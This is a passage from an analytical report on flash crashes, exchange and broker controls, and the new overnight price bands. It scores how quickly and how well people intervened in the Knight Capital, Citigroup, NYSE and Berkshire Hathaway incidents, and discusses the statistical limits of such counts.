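An analyst can also record a crash that spans several markets as a single event and list everything affected under it, as suggested for May 6, 2010. The fall on July 28 would then be one event with entries for the share on Nextrade and the contract on Hyperliquid. Two moves belong to the same event only if they overlap in time and the analyst can name the link between them, such as arbitrage, a shared reference price or the same forced seller.

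That rule is harder to apply to August 6, when Samsung Electro-Mechanics and the drug company Alteogen also opened at a price limit on Nextrade, in their case the upper one, on trades of one share each. There is no known link between those orders and the SK Hynix trade, so the three are separate events, though they involve the same weakness in the venue. Counting every affected market over the two days gives six crashes and spikes, and counting linked moves once gives four. An analyst who wants independent observations should also group the three events from August 6, which reduces the count to two.

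Losses can also be counted twice. The 80 billion won and the $57.4 million in the July coverage are the same positions in two currencies. Compensation repays losses already in the table, so it should have its own column and not be added to the total.

The easiest mistake is to merge a US list with an Asian or European one by local date, which will count three of the crashes twice. The August 6 crash took place on the evening of August 5 in New York, and Allium's page dates Bloomberg's report to August 5. The sterling crash fell on October 6 in New York, and the yen crash on January 2. Each entry should therefore give the start time in UTC, with the local time beside it.

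## Listing the controls people have and how fast each works

In the cases from other markets, people mostly acted after the price had reversed, partly because most controls that people operate take longer to work than a crash lasts.

A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. Understanding what a screen shows takes longer. Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realize that her king is in trouble. Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies found that drivers take about 1.5 seconds to brake for a surprise obstacle, even though they have practiced braking for years. Under the Nanex rule, a mini flash crash must start and finish within 1.5 seconds, and the average crash in Golub's sample took 0.4 seconds.

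The table lists the controls roughly in the order they can act. The times are approximate, because firms' systems and staffing differ.

| Control | Who decides | Human or automatic | Time to act | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling an order | A trader or a program | Either | Seconds for a person, far less for a program | The firm's log; an anonymous cancellation in exchange data |
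| Broker's pre-trade checks | The broker, in advance | Automatic | Microseconds | The broker's log of rejected orders |
| Exchange limits on order prices | The exchange, in advance | Automatic | Microseconds | A rejection message to the sender |
| Kill switch | Risk staff, exchange staff or a preset trigger | Either | Milliseconds once triggered; a person may need half a minute to decide | Firm and exchange logs; a burst of cancellations |
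| Price bands and trading pauses | The exchanges, in advance | Automatic, apart from pauses in a straddle state | Bands at once, pauses after 15 seconds | Public halt lists and LULD reports |
| Regulatory halt | Staff of the listing exchange | Usually human | Usually minutes | A public message with a reason code |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges, in advance | Automatic | Seconds after the index crosses the threshold | Public halt messages |
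| Canceling trades | An exchange official | Human | Up to an hour or more | Canceled trades in the public data; quarterly counts |

The SEC can also suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days, but it uses that power for problems such as suspected fraud, which unfold over days or weeks.

### Stopping an order before it trades

A trader can cancel an order only before it trades, and a market order usually trades within milliseconds. Cancellation works better against a program that sells in small pieces, such as the one a mutual fund ran for about 20 minutes on May 6, 2010.

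Brokers must check orders before the orders reach an exchange. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The rule requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, as Courthouse News reported. The controls must also catch orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size.

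Suppose a broker limits a customer to buying $10 million of stock, and the customer's faulty program sends 100 orders a second, each for 1,000 shares at $50. Each order is worth $50,000 and passes a check on order size. The orders total $5 million a second, so the limit stops the program after two seconds, by which time a 1.5-second crash could be over. A $1 million limit would stop it after 0.2 seconds, but would also block a legitimate purchase of $1.5 million. A check for duplicate orders might act sooner than either limit.

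The thresholds mainly protect the broker from losses it can't cover. They do much less to protect the market when few bids are waiting. In the first section's example of a thin order book, a sale of 100 shares at $19.40 moved the price 3 percent. That order is worth only $1,940, so no sensible credit limit would block it.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance describes periodic testing of these controls as the basis for the chief executive's yearly certification. Supervisors can ask to see the tests and the broker's logs. The rule doesn't require firms to publish how many orders the controls blocked, so outsiders can't count the crashes they prevented.

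Exchanges run their own checks. Nasdaq rejects a limit order to sell if its price is too far below the national best bid, and a limit order to buy if its price is too far above the national best offer. The allowed distance is the greater of 10 percent or 50 cents, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). If the best bid is $50.00, Nasdaq rejects a limit order to sell at $44.00 before it enters the system.

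This check has two gaps that matter for flash crashes. It exempts intermarket sweep orders, the type that Golub and colleagues blamed for most of the mini flash crashes they studied. It also measures from the current bid, which each order can lower, so a run of orders can all pass the check and still push the price down by much more than 10 percent.

### Kill switches and the European rule

Besides the kill switches inside trading firms, many exchanges offer their own, which help when a firm's system has failed. Neither kind can reverse a completed trade. If a program has bought $200 million of stock by mistake, the firm still owns the stock after someone presses the switch, and it may have to sell into a falling market. Pressing the switch can also cancel orders that were hedging the firm's other positions.

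These costs give staff a good reason to check before they act. Suppose an alert reaches a risk manager five seconds after a program goes wrong. She takes 1.5 seconds to notice it, 20 seconds to look at the program's orders and 2 seconds to press the switch. The total is 28.5 seconds, 19 times the length of a 1.5-second crash. A preset trigger avoids this delay, but it can't distinguish a faulty program from a sound one that is losing money that day.

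The US rule requires risk controls but doesn't name a kill switch. Since January 2018, the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all venues. Firms must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that they can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must at all times either have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does.

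The same regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event, but it sets no deadline for the person who receives an alert to respond. Five seconds is fast enough to catch a program that keeps misfiring, but most mini flash crashes would be over before the alert arrived.

Recent guidance has focused on whether the people in charge understand the systems. The UK kept the European rules after leaving the EU. In an August 2025 review of trading firms, the FCA reported that compliance staff at some of them needed more technical knowledge. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 suggested that brokers using AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, consider where a person should supervise or approve the agents' actions. That advice isn't specific to trading. A person could approve a plan to sell 75,000 contracts over an afternoon, but not each of the thousands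 of orders that carry it out.

### Pauses, halts and circuit breakers

The daytime trading pause starts automatically and gives people time to make decisions. In May 2010, market makers' staff had to check their data while prices were still moving. Today, if a stock paused, they would have five minutes to check, about 200 times the length of a mini flash crash.

A regulatory halt usually depends on a person. Under the SEC's definition, the exchange that lists a stock can stop trading in it everywhere, for example because news is coming or because a halt is necessary for a fair and orderly market. News halts can be quick because staff often get a warning, which they don't get before a flash crash. Companies listed on Nasdaq must tell the exchange at least ten minutes before releasing important news between 7:00 a.m. and 8:00 p.m., according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins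 Sunday* (2026).

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. The 7 and 13 percent halts last 15 minutes, can each happen only once a day, and do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day. Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* describes the halts as coordinated across the stock, options and futures exchanges, but sterling trading had no such coordination in 2016.

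On November 5, 2026, the 7 percent threshold for the first halt was 7,150.42 on the S&P 500, about 200 points below the day's low. The index would have had to fall to 6,689.10 for the second halt and 6,150.90 for the third. The first threshold last stopped the market in March 2020, on four days.

The present rule would have halted trading on May 6, 2010. At its low, the S&P 500 was about 8.6 percent below its previous close, because the plunge came on top of the morning's fall. The circuit breaker in force at the time required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which fell slightly less than that. Nobody can say whether a 15-minute halt would have helped, since prices mostly recovered within that time without one.

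Overnight trading may shorten the halt that follows a 20 percent fall. A notice from the SEC (2020) describes a Nasdaq proposal to resume trading on the next trading day as on any other day, which then meant 4:00 a.m. With a night session, the next trading day begins at 9:00 p.m. Unless the exchanges have adjusted the rule, a market halted at 2:00 p.m. could reopen seven hours later, when few people are trading.

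### Canceling trades afterwards

A firm that wants an exchange to cancel a clearly erroneous trade generally has to ask within 30 minutes, and exchange officials aim to decide within about 30 minutes of the request. The process can therefore take about an hour, which is 2,400 times as long as a 1.5-second crash. It can still work after the crash is over, as long as officials cancel the trade before it has led to too many others.

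The delay can also leave traders short if they buy at the low and sell the shares, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase. On May 6, 2010, some market makers stayed out of the market partly because they feared this. Exchanges now review few daytime trades, but Nasdaq's cancellation rules also apply in the new night session.

### Which events a person can interrupt

In a crash shorter than about two seconds, people can only set limits beforehand and repair some of the damage afterwards.

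In an event that lasts between two seconds and about half a minute, a person can act only if she is already watching the right program and is allowed to stop it without asking anyone. The E-mini's last plunge on May 6, 2010, lasted about 14 seconds before an automatic pause interrupted it. If an event lasts longer than half a minute, traders and risk managers have a realistic chance of stopping their own programs. An exchange probably needs several minutes because it has to judge a stock from the outside.

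An analyst could count a crash as an opportunity to intervene only if it lasted at least 30 seconds, then repeat the count with cutoffs of 10 and 60 seconds. These cutoffs are rough because no known public dataset records how long people take to decide whether to intervene.

A program can keep running after a crash it caused has ended, so the program and the crash should be timed separately. If a faulty program sets off a one-second crash every minute for an hour, no one can interrupt any single crash, but a person who stops the program after five minutes prevents 55 of the 60. Counting each crash separately would show no opportunities to intervene. The record should give the time from the program's first bad order until someone stopped it, and how long each price move lasted.

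### The case for judgment and the case for preset limits

Unlike a fixed limit, a person can find out why a price is moving. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), by Griffiths of the exchange operator MEMX, gives an example from the overnight session of April 7, 2025. News about tariffs pushed Tesla's stock to between 7.4 and 11.5 percent below its reference price, and Nvidia's to between 5.3 and 10 percent below. Both stocks had moved to a new price level and weren't fluctuating much.

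A fixed 10 percent band on large stocks would have cut off about $155 million of that session's trading, or 7.2 percent of its value. Some of that trading was at prices that buyers and sellers reasonably thought were right, and a person who had read the news could have let those trades continue. Better-designed limits could also block fewer of them, and Griffiths recommends bands that move with recent trades in the busiest stocks.

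Preset limits act faster than people can, which is reason enough to use them for the shortest crashes. They also make the outcome more predictable. A market maker is more willing to bid in a falling market if she knows at what price trading will stop and which trades will stand. And if the limit was set on a calm day, a tired employee doesn't have to decide at 3:00 a.m. whether to halt trading in a well-known stock and then explain the halt to the company in the morning.

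The two sides disagree partly because they have different events in mind. Human judgment is most useful when a price move lasts for minutes and its cause is unclear, but only preset limits can act on a move that lasts a second. The daytime pause combines the two reasonably well, because the limit stops trading and people then have time to decide what the stock is worth. The new overnight rules don't include this automatic pause.

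### The overnight rules

The SEC approved price bands for overnight trading on August 5, 2026. As of December 3, exchanges still planned to start overnight trading at 9:00 p.m. Eastern on Sunday, December 6. *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) counts five exchanges with conditional approval, and *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (Graham, 2026) lists NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe, 24X and MEMX as planning to launch. The National Law Review expected Nasdaq and NYSE Arca to open on December 6.

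The bands apply from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., Sunday night through Friday morning. Unlike the daytime bands, they normally stay fixed for the whole session. The listing exchange takes two prices, the official close and the last trade of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. It sets the lower band 20 percent below the lower price and the upper band 20 percent above the higher one. (The National Law Review gives the second time as 7:30 p.m., which is the time that Blue Ocean, an existing overnight venue, uses for its own bands.)

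Suppose a stock closes at $50.00 and falls to $46.00 on bad news by 7:45 p.m. Its overnight bands are $36.80 and $60.00. During the day, a Tier 1 stock with a $46.00 reference price would reach its lower band at $43.70.

Low-priced stocks get much wider bands in percentage terms, because each band must be at least $3.00 from its reference price if the stock closed at $1.00 or more. For a $10.00 stock, the bands are $7.00 and $13.00, or 30 percent either way. For a $2.50 stock, the lower band would be below zero, so the price could fall to a penny without touching it. The exchanges told the SEC that they wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, but the minimum leaves stocks at $3.00 or less with no floor at night. Stocks that closed below $1.00 also have no floor, because their bands must be at least $1.00 from the reference price.

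#### What the listing exchange has to decide

Trading venues must prevent trades outside the bands, but a stock that reaches its band doesn't pause automatically. The listing exchange may declare a regulatory halt, for instance when traders keep sending orders outside the bands. If it does, the stock stays closed until at least 4:00 a.m.

The exchanges leave out the automatic pause mainly because a stock needs an auction to reopen, and they expect too few traders at night for a good one. Griffiths found that an average of 1,282 stocks and funds traded overnight each day in April and May 2025, with a median volume of 288 shares. An auction with so few shares could easily reopen a stock at another bad price.

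A mistaken halt does much more harm at night, though. A halt at 9:05 p.m. lasts almost seven hours, 83 times as long as a daytime pause, while one at 3:50 a.m. may last only ten minutes. An official who sees the same price pattern at both times has far more reason to hesitate at 9:05, although a halt then would also protect investors for longer. Because nothing triggers the halt automatically, the official may wait as long as she likes.

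Nasdaq has dedicated overnight surveillance staff. But companies that release news at night don't have to give the usual ten minutes' notice, so the staff may learn of it when everyone else does. They will have to work out whether a 20 percent fall reflects real news, a typing error or a faulty program, with few other market prices for comparison.

A halted stock may have less protection when it reopens than it had before. *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026), from Nasdaq UTP SIP, the processor that combines data for Nasdaq-listed stocks, confirms that no price bands apply between 4:00 and 9:30 a.m. The exchanges left price bands out of that period so that prices could respond to company news, and the SEC expects more traders to be present by then.

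#### How to count the decisions

There will probably be few decisions to count at first. The exchanges used data from Blue Ocean and bands of 18 percent as a stand-in, and estimated that the rule would affect an average of 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other securities a night, none in the S&P 500. That is about one security a night, or 250 a year, compared with 43 automatic pauses on an average day in 2025. The data came from one venue before the exchanges had opened, so the real number could be quite different.

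The plan's quarterly reports are to cover the overnight rules, starting with the first full quarter. If trading starts on schedule, that quarter runs from January to March 2027, and its report is due around the end of April. That report may leave out December, when staff will be making these decisions for the first time. At one security a night, the quarter would provide about 60 cases. If exchanges halted half of them, the margin of error on that share would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points.

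The analyst needs to record both the times an exchange halted a stock and the times it could have but didn't. An analyst with overnight quote data can find many of the missed halts by applying the daytime test to the night bands and recording each time the best offer stays at the lower band, or the best bid at the upper band, for 15 seconds. Each case would have led to an automatic pause during the day, but at night exchange staff decide whether to halt the stock. The analyst can then measure how long staff took to halt it and what the price did when they left it open.

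The halt code alone may not identify a halt for overnight volatility, because the exchanges expect to use existing codes. At about 8:55 p.m., the data processor republishes halts left over from the previous session, which are not new decisions. Halts for stock splits, mergers and similar events begin between 8:00 and 9:00 p.m. and end at 8:00 a.m. An analyst should keep halts that first appear between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m., then check the reason for each.

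If a listing exchange fails to supply a stock's bands for a given night, the processor publishes none and doesn't reuse the previous night's, according to Nasdaq UTP SIP. Those nights need a separate category, because a crash in that stock would have no band to reach and so would be missing from the list of decisions.

The exchanges plan to replace these rules by the end of 2027 with bands that move during the night and may be narrower. The fixed bands may last only about a year, so an analyst who wants to compare human decisions with automatic pauses should save the quote data and halt messages from the start.

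## Scoring whether people intervened successfully

Analysts can easily disagree about whether an intervention succeeded, so they should settle the rules before scoring any cases. In August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large US broker, took 45 minutes to shut down a program that had sent millions of unwanted orders. One of their repairs spread the fault, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A loose rule would still count this as a success because they did eventually stop the program.

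### A coding procedure

The unit to score is the fault, meaning the program, order or exchange system that has gone wrong, and not each crash it causes.

1. Decide whether there was an intervention opportunity, counting the 30-second minimum from the first warning to the end of the fault. A warning counts even if nobody read it. Otherwise the worst failures, in which nobody was looking, would drop out of the count.

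2. Record when the fault reached the market, when a person recognized it, when someone decided what to do, when they did it and when it worked. These times give four intervals:

   **time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect**

Detection time ends when a person understands that something is wrong, which can be long after an alert appears on a screen. It should be recorded as negative if someone finds the fault before the fault reaches the market.

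3. Record the loss before the action and the loss after it. Most sources give only a total. In that case, enter the total and leave the split blank, or use a substitute such as the number of shares traded.

4. Assign one of the five outcomes in the table.

5. Have a second person code the case separately, and keep a note of any disagreement.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Stopped before serious harm | A person ended the fault before it crossed the harm threshold |
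| Stopped after harm | A person ended the fault, but too late to meet that test |
| Action without effect | Someone acted, and the fault carried on |
| Action that made things worse | Someone's action added to the harm, even if people later ended the fault |
| No action | Someone could have acted and nobody did, as with the mutual fund's selling program on May 6, 2010 |

Analysts choose the harm threshold, so they should publish it with the results. In the cases below, serious harm means that anyone lost at least $1 million or any stock moved at least 5 percent.

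Needless stops should be listed separately, because a success rate doesn't count them and an exchange could raise its rate by halting stocks at the slightest doubt. The SEC found that on March 31, 2015, the exchange NYSE Arca mistakenly halted 134 securities across the whole market and took about 20 minutes to lift the halt.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight was installing new software for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program that handled small investors' orders. A technician failed to copy the software to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched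 Power Peg on.

Power Peg sent out a large order in small pieces and was supposed to stop once the whole order had traded. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the code. On August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders with the setting switched on. It kept sending pieces of these orders after they had been filled, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

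Staff had a warning well before that. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic block enforced it. Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At that average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second.

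The staff then looked for the cause while the servers kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old function, Power Peg, so orders arriving there now set it off as well. Knight had no procedures for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

This counts as an opportunity in which staff acted and made things worse. The SEC doesn't say when they attempted the failed repair, so we can't tell how much of the loss came after it. Spread evenly, the loss comes to about $10 million a minute, which would have passed the $1 million threshold in six seconds. This is only a rough guide, because Knight lost the money on the positions it was left with. It suggests that staff had almost no chance of stopping the fault before serious harm once the market had opened. Their realistic chance was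 in the 89 minutes between the first email and the opening.

The fault also moved prices. The prices of 37 stocks changed by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in them.

### Citigroup's London desk, May 2, 2022

Two UK regulators investigated this case and together fined Citigroup's London broker about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) has the most precise times. The other account is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms.

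A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks. The trader checked one field on the screen, which normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

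A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the PRA, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the rest with one click. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it at entry | $248 billion |
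| The trading system rejected it because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |
| Still waiting to be sold when the trader canceled | $24.6 billion |
| Total entered | $444 billion |

Hard blocks and suspensions stopped $411 billion, or 93 percent of the order. These controls are automatic, so the people involved get no credit for that amount.

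The selling began at 8:56:40 a.m., and the system produced 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds. The team that usually watched for such alerts was on leave. The desk covering for it phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling, but didn't connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 notices about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, when the selling had been over for 20 minutes.

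The trader found the mistake without help at 9:07, when a risk screen showed an $800 million bet against the market instead of the expected $1.075 billion bet on it. The cancellation took several attempts and went through at 9:10:30. Detection took a little over 10 minutes, three-quarters of the total time, so having someone read the alerts would have helped much more than a faster cancel button.

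Within five minutes of the first sale, an index of European stocks outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The trader didn't notice anything until roughly five minutes later. The cancellation therefore came too late to stop the fall, but it prevented up to $24.6 billion in further sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The outcome is scored as "stopped after harm".

The risk screen can't be used to split that loss because it must have included other trades. The gap between the two positions was $1.875 billion, more than the faulty order sold in total.

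The PRA also describes an earlier case, from May 2018, in which people bypassed an automatic control. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was too big. The desk responsible for rejected orders saw only the purchase. It split that order in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, into the closing auction. Nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The desk's action made things worse, because the exchange had blocked both orders and Citigroup would have avoided this loss if the desk had done nothing.

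### NYSE's missing auctions, January 24, 2023

NYSE normally sets each stock's first price of the day in an auction. On January 24, 2023, it opened 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without one. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (March 2026), a settled order with a $9 million fine, gives a minute-by-minute account.

The evening before, staff had turned on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off, and left the backup running. Around 11:00 p.m. an automatic check on the backup failed. Staff assumed the unfinished maintenance explained the failure and marked the check as resolved.

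Early in the morning the backup sent the public data feed an empty quote, with a price and size of zero, for each of the 2,824 securities. NYSE's primary system treated a stock as already open if that feed had a quote for it. Mismatched message numbers then alerted staff that both systems were running. At 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the primary system, clearing the primary's memory. But another internal system had stored the empty quotes and passed them back after the restart. By about 3:33 a.m. the staff believed they had fixed everything.

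At 9:30 the primary system skipped the auctions. One company's stock swung by more than 27 percent within milliseconds, and 84 securities soon went into trading pauses. Staff confirmed that prices had stayed at the bands long enough to trigger the pauses, but they didn't find out why the bands were in the wrong place. At 9:48 NYSE told the market "STATUS: NORMAL". Staff discovered at 10:09 that auctions were missing, and at 10:53 they were still trying to work out how many.

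News summaries of such orders can be slightly wrong. Stempel (2026), in *NYSE fined US$9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market*, reports that NYSE took 83 minutes to recognize the scope of the damage, but at that point, 10:53, staff knew only that the problem was wider than they had thought.

The first price swings were too fast for anyone to stop, so the chance to intervene came overnight, in the ten and a half hours between the failed check and the opening. Staff acted at 1:48 a.m. but did not fix the fault, so this counts as an action without effect. Later repairs belong in a separate column. Market makers reopened the paused stocks with auctions, and NYSE canceled more than 4,000 trades and paid its members over $5.77 million.

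The repairs can also hide the event from anyone who looks for it in price data. According to NYSE's statement, reprinted by Markets Media (2023), the exchange also marked about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused securities as "aberrant" so that they wouldn't count toward the day's high or low. An analyst who cleans the data by removing canceled and specially marked trades could delete most of the evidence of the crash. It's safer to search the original records as well and list the events that appear only there.

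### The faulty price bands, June 3, 2024

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) runs the public data feed for NYSE-listed stocks. On June 3, 2024, it sent out faulty price bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. In a statement quoted by The Stack (2024), the CTA said new software may have caused the problem. It fixed the bands by switching to a second data center that was still running the old version.

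The bands wrongly paused trading in some stocks. NYSE later had to separate these false pauses from the genuine ones, according to its notices collected in Markets Media's *NYSE Equities* (2024). Its first public notice came at 9:52, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024), so someone had recognized a problem by then. The fault lasted up to 57 minutes, and the outcome is "stopped after harm".

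The worst damage was in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had been trading at about $622,000 each. Fortune (2024) reported that about a dozen trades went through at $185.10 around 9:50. NYSE quickly halted the stock and kept it closed for an hour and three-quarters.

*Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) gives the fullest account of the reopening. Galik is the chief executive of Interactive Brokers, which lost money that day, and he was asking the SEC for rule changes. He says the public feed kept showing a last price of about $185 throughout the halt, and many individual investors placed market orders hoping to buy at that price. The stock reopened at 11:35:54 at $648,000. Within 98 seconds it reached $741,971, 19 percent above its price before the fault, then fell by more than $100,000 within seconds.

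NYSE canceled the low-priced trades but not the high-priced ones. According to Fortune, it said it would cancel trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30, which is exactly 3 percent below $622,390, probably the reference price. A limit 3 percent above that price would have been $641,061.70, and the reopening trades at $648,000 would have been canceled too. But the exchanges decided that they had no power to review those trades, because the prices were inside the bands in force at the time. Interactive Brokers lost about $48 million, according to *Interactive Brokers realized losses of $48 million on Berkshire Hathaway trade issue* (2024).

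The Berkshire halt is the hardest case to score. It stopped the trades at $185, but NYSE reopened the stock before canceling those trades shortly before 4:00 p.m. Galik argues that many investors would have withdrawn their orders if NYSE had corrected the price first. That is plausible, but nobody can check how many would have, and he had an interest in the answer. The best available code is "made things worse", with low confidence.

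### The coded cases

| Case | Who could act | Time to detect | Time to stop | Known harm | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Technology staff | Positions seen at the open; cause found later, time unknown | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million lost | Made things worse | High |
| Citigroup, 2018 | Execution desk | Unknown | Never stopped | $2.7 million lost | Made things worse | Moderate |
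| Citigroup, 2022 | Trader and two monitoring teams | About 10 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds | $48 million lost | Stopped after harm | High |
| NYSE auctions, 2023 | Overnight staff | Part of the fault found before the open | Not stopped before the open | More than 4,000 trades canceled, $5.77 million paid | Action without effect | High |
| CTA price bands, 2024 | Staff running the data feed | At most 22 minutes | Up to 57 minutes | As many as 40 stocks halted | Stopped after harm | Moderate |
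| Berkshire halt, 2024 | NYSE staff | Almost at once | Price spiked again on reopening | About $48 million lost by one broker | Made things worse | Low |

People stopped none of the six faults before serious harm, a success rate of 0 percent. They stopped two after harm had occurred, and counting those as successes raises the rate to 33 percent. Counting Knight's eventual shutdown as well raises it to 50 percent. If serious harm meant only a loss of at least $50 million, the Citigroup trader would have acted in time in 2022.

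"No action" does not appear in the table, partly because the procedure gives each fault only one outcome. If each team that could have acted in the 2022 Citigroup case had its own row, two of the three would score "no action". Separate rows would be a reasonable way to compare teams, but they would count the same fault three times.

In the Knight case, the 2022 Citigroup case and the NYSE auction case, staff had a warning before the fault reached the market. Hindsight can make them look more careless than they were, because investigators who know how a case ended can search the records for the message that mattered, and they don't usually report how many similar messages turned out to be harmless. If Knight's staff received thousands of harmless error emails a month, ignoring 97 more was a much easier mistake to make.

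### Why the share is not a success rate

Enforcement files seldom include faults that someone stopped quickly. The two cases from June 2024 come from other sources, but they too became public because something went badly wrong, such as the 99.97 percent fall in Berkshire Hathaway. A price band that someone corrects before the opening doesn't make the news.

The effect on the numbers is easiest to see with odds, which are successes divided by failures:

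**published odds = true odds × (chance that a success becomes public ÷ chance that a failure becomes public)**

Suppose people have 1,000 opportunities to intervene in a year and succeed in 800. One in 20 of the failures becomes public, and one in 800 of the successes. The public record then contains ten failures and one success, so the published success rate is 9 percent when the true rate is 80 percent. If no successes become public, the published rate is zero whether the true rate is 5 percent or 95 percent. The 0 percent success rate in the coded cases is therefore almost no evidence about how often people succeed.

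Many failures are also not publicly known, especially the smaller ones. The 2018 Citigroup case became public six years later, as background to the much bigger failure of 2022. In a similar case in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and produced automated quotes from it on Monday morning. The SEC mentions the case in its order on Knight's 2012 failure but doesn't say how long the quotes ran or who stopped them, so the case can't be coded.

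Counting hidden failures would lower the measured success rate, while counting hidden successes would raise it. There are probably far more hidden successes than hidden failures, because most faults start small and firms have strong reasons to stop them early. This is a judgment that no public count supports.

The cases are still useful for comparing how interventions fail. For example, the slow step in the 2022 Citigroup case was noticing the fault, while Knight's staff saw the positions at once but couldn't find the cause.

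### How wide the uncertainty is

Even a fair sample leaves a lot of doubt if it is small. Suppose an analyst obtains ten opportunities chosen at random and people succeeded in seven. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the true rate:

**range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the calculation is (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 40 to 89 percent. Ten cases are therefore too few to show whether people fail more often than they succeed or fail only about one time in nine.

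With 70 successes in 100 cases, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. If the rate is near 70 percent, an analyst needs roughly 80 cases to get a range of about 10 percentage points either way.

For six cases, the same formula gives a range of 0 to 39 percent if none were successes and 10 to 70 percent if two were. It would be a mistake to attach those ranges to the coded table, because the formula allows only for chance in drawing a random sample. These cases weren't drawn at random, so the true success rate could easily be above 39 percent.

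The formula also assumes the cases are independent, but two of the six come from Citigroup and another two from the same faulty price bands. A sample of 80 faults from four firms would mostly describe those four firms, so the number of firms matters as much as the number of faults.

### Where the denominator could come from

The missing successes are probably in records that firms and exchanges already keep. A regulator could collect them without publishing any firm's name.

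Kill-switch logs are the simplest place to start. Each entry should include the time, the orders canceled, the reason, and whether a person or a preset limit triggered the switch. Exchanges that offer their own switches would have logs covering many firms, so a few requests could produce a large sample. Someone would have to remove the tests and false alarms, because stopping a program that was working properly is not a success. The logs also leave out faults that a trader fixed by changing a setting or canceling a few orders.

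Firms' incident registers should include many of those. Citigroup reviewed its 2018 mistake internally and told the PRA about the resulting work within weeks, so supervisors already see some of this material. But each firm decides what is serious enough to record. A firm that records every small slip will seem to have more faults than a careless one, and a higher success rate, since people catch most small slips early. A regulator would need to set one definition for all firms, such as any unintended order that reached a market.

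Exchanges would have to supply their decisions on halting trading and canceling trades, along with their reasons, including the times when staff considered acting and decided against it. The LULD Plan lists a report on clearly erroneous trades for the second quarter of 2024, which should cover the Berkshire cancellations. A count of canceled trades wouldn't include the Interactive Brokers petition that the exchanges turned down, although refusing it was also a human decision.

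With two of these records, an analyst can estimate how many faults are missing from both. Suppose that over one quarter the kill-switch logs contain 60 real faults, the incident registers contain 50, and 30 appear in both. If the two records are independent, the estimated total is:

**60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 faults**

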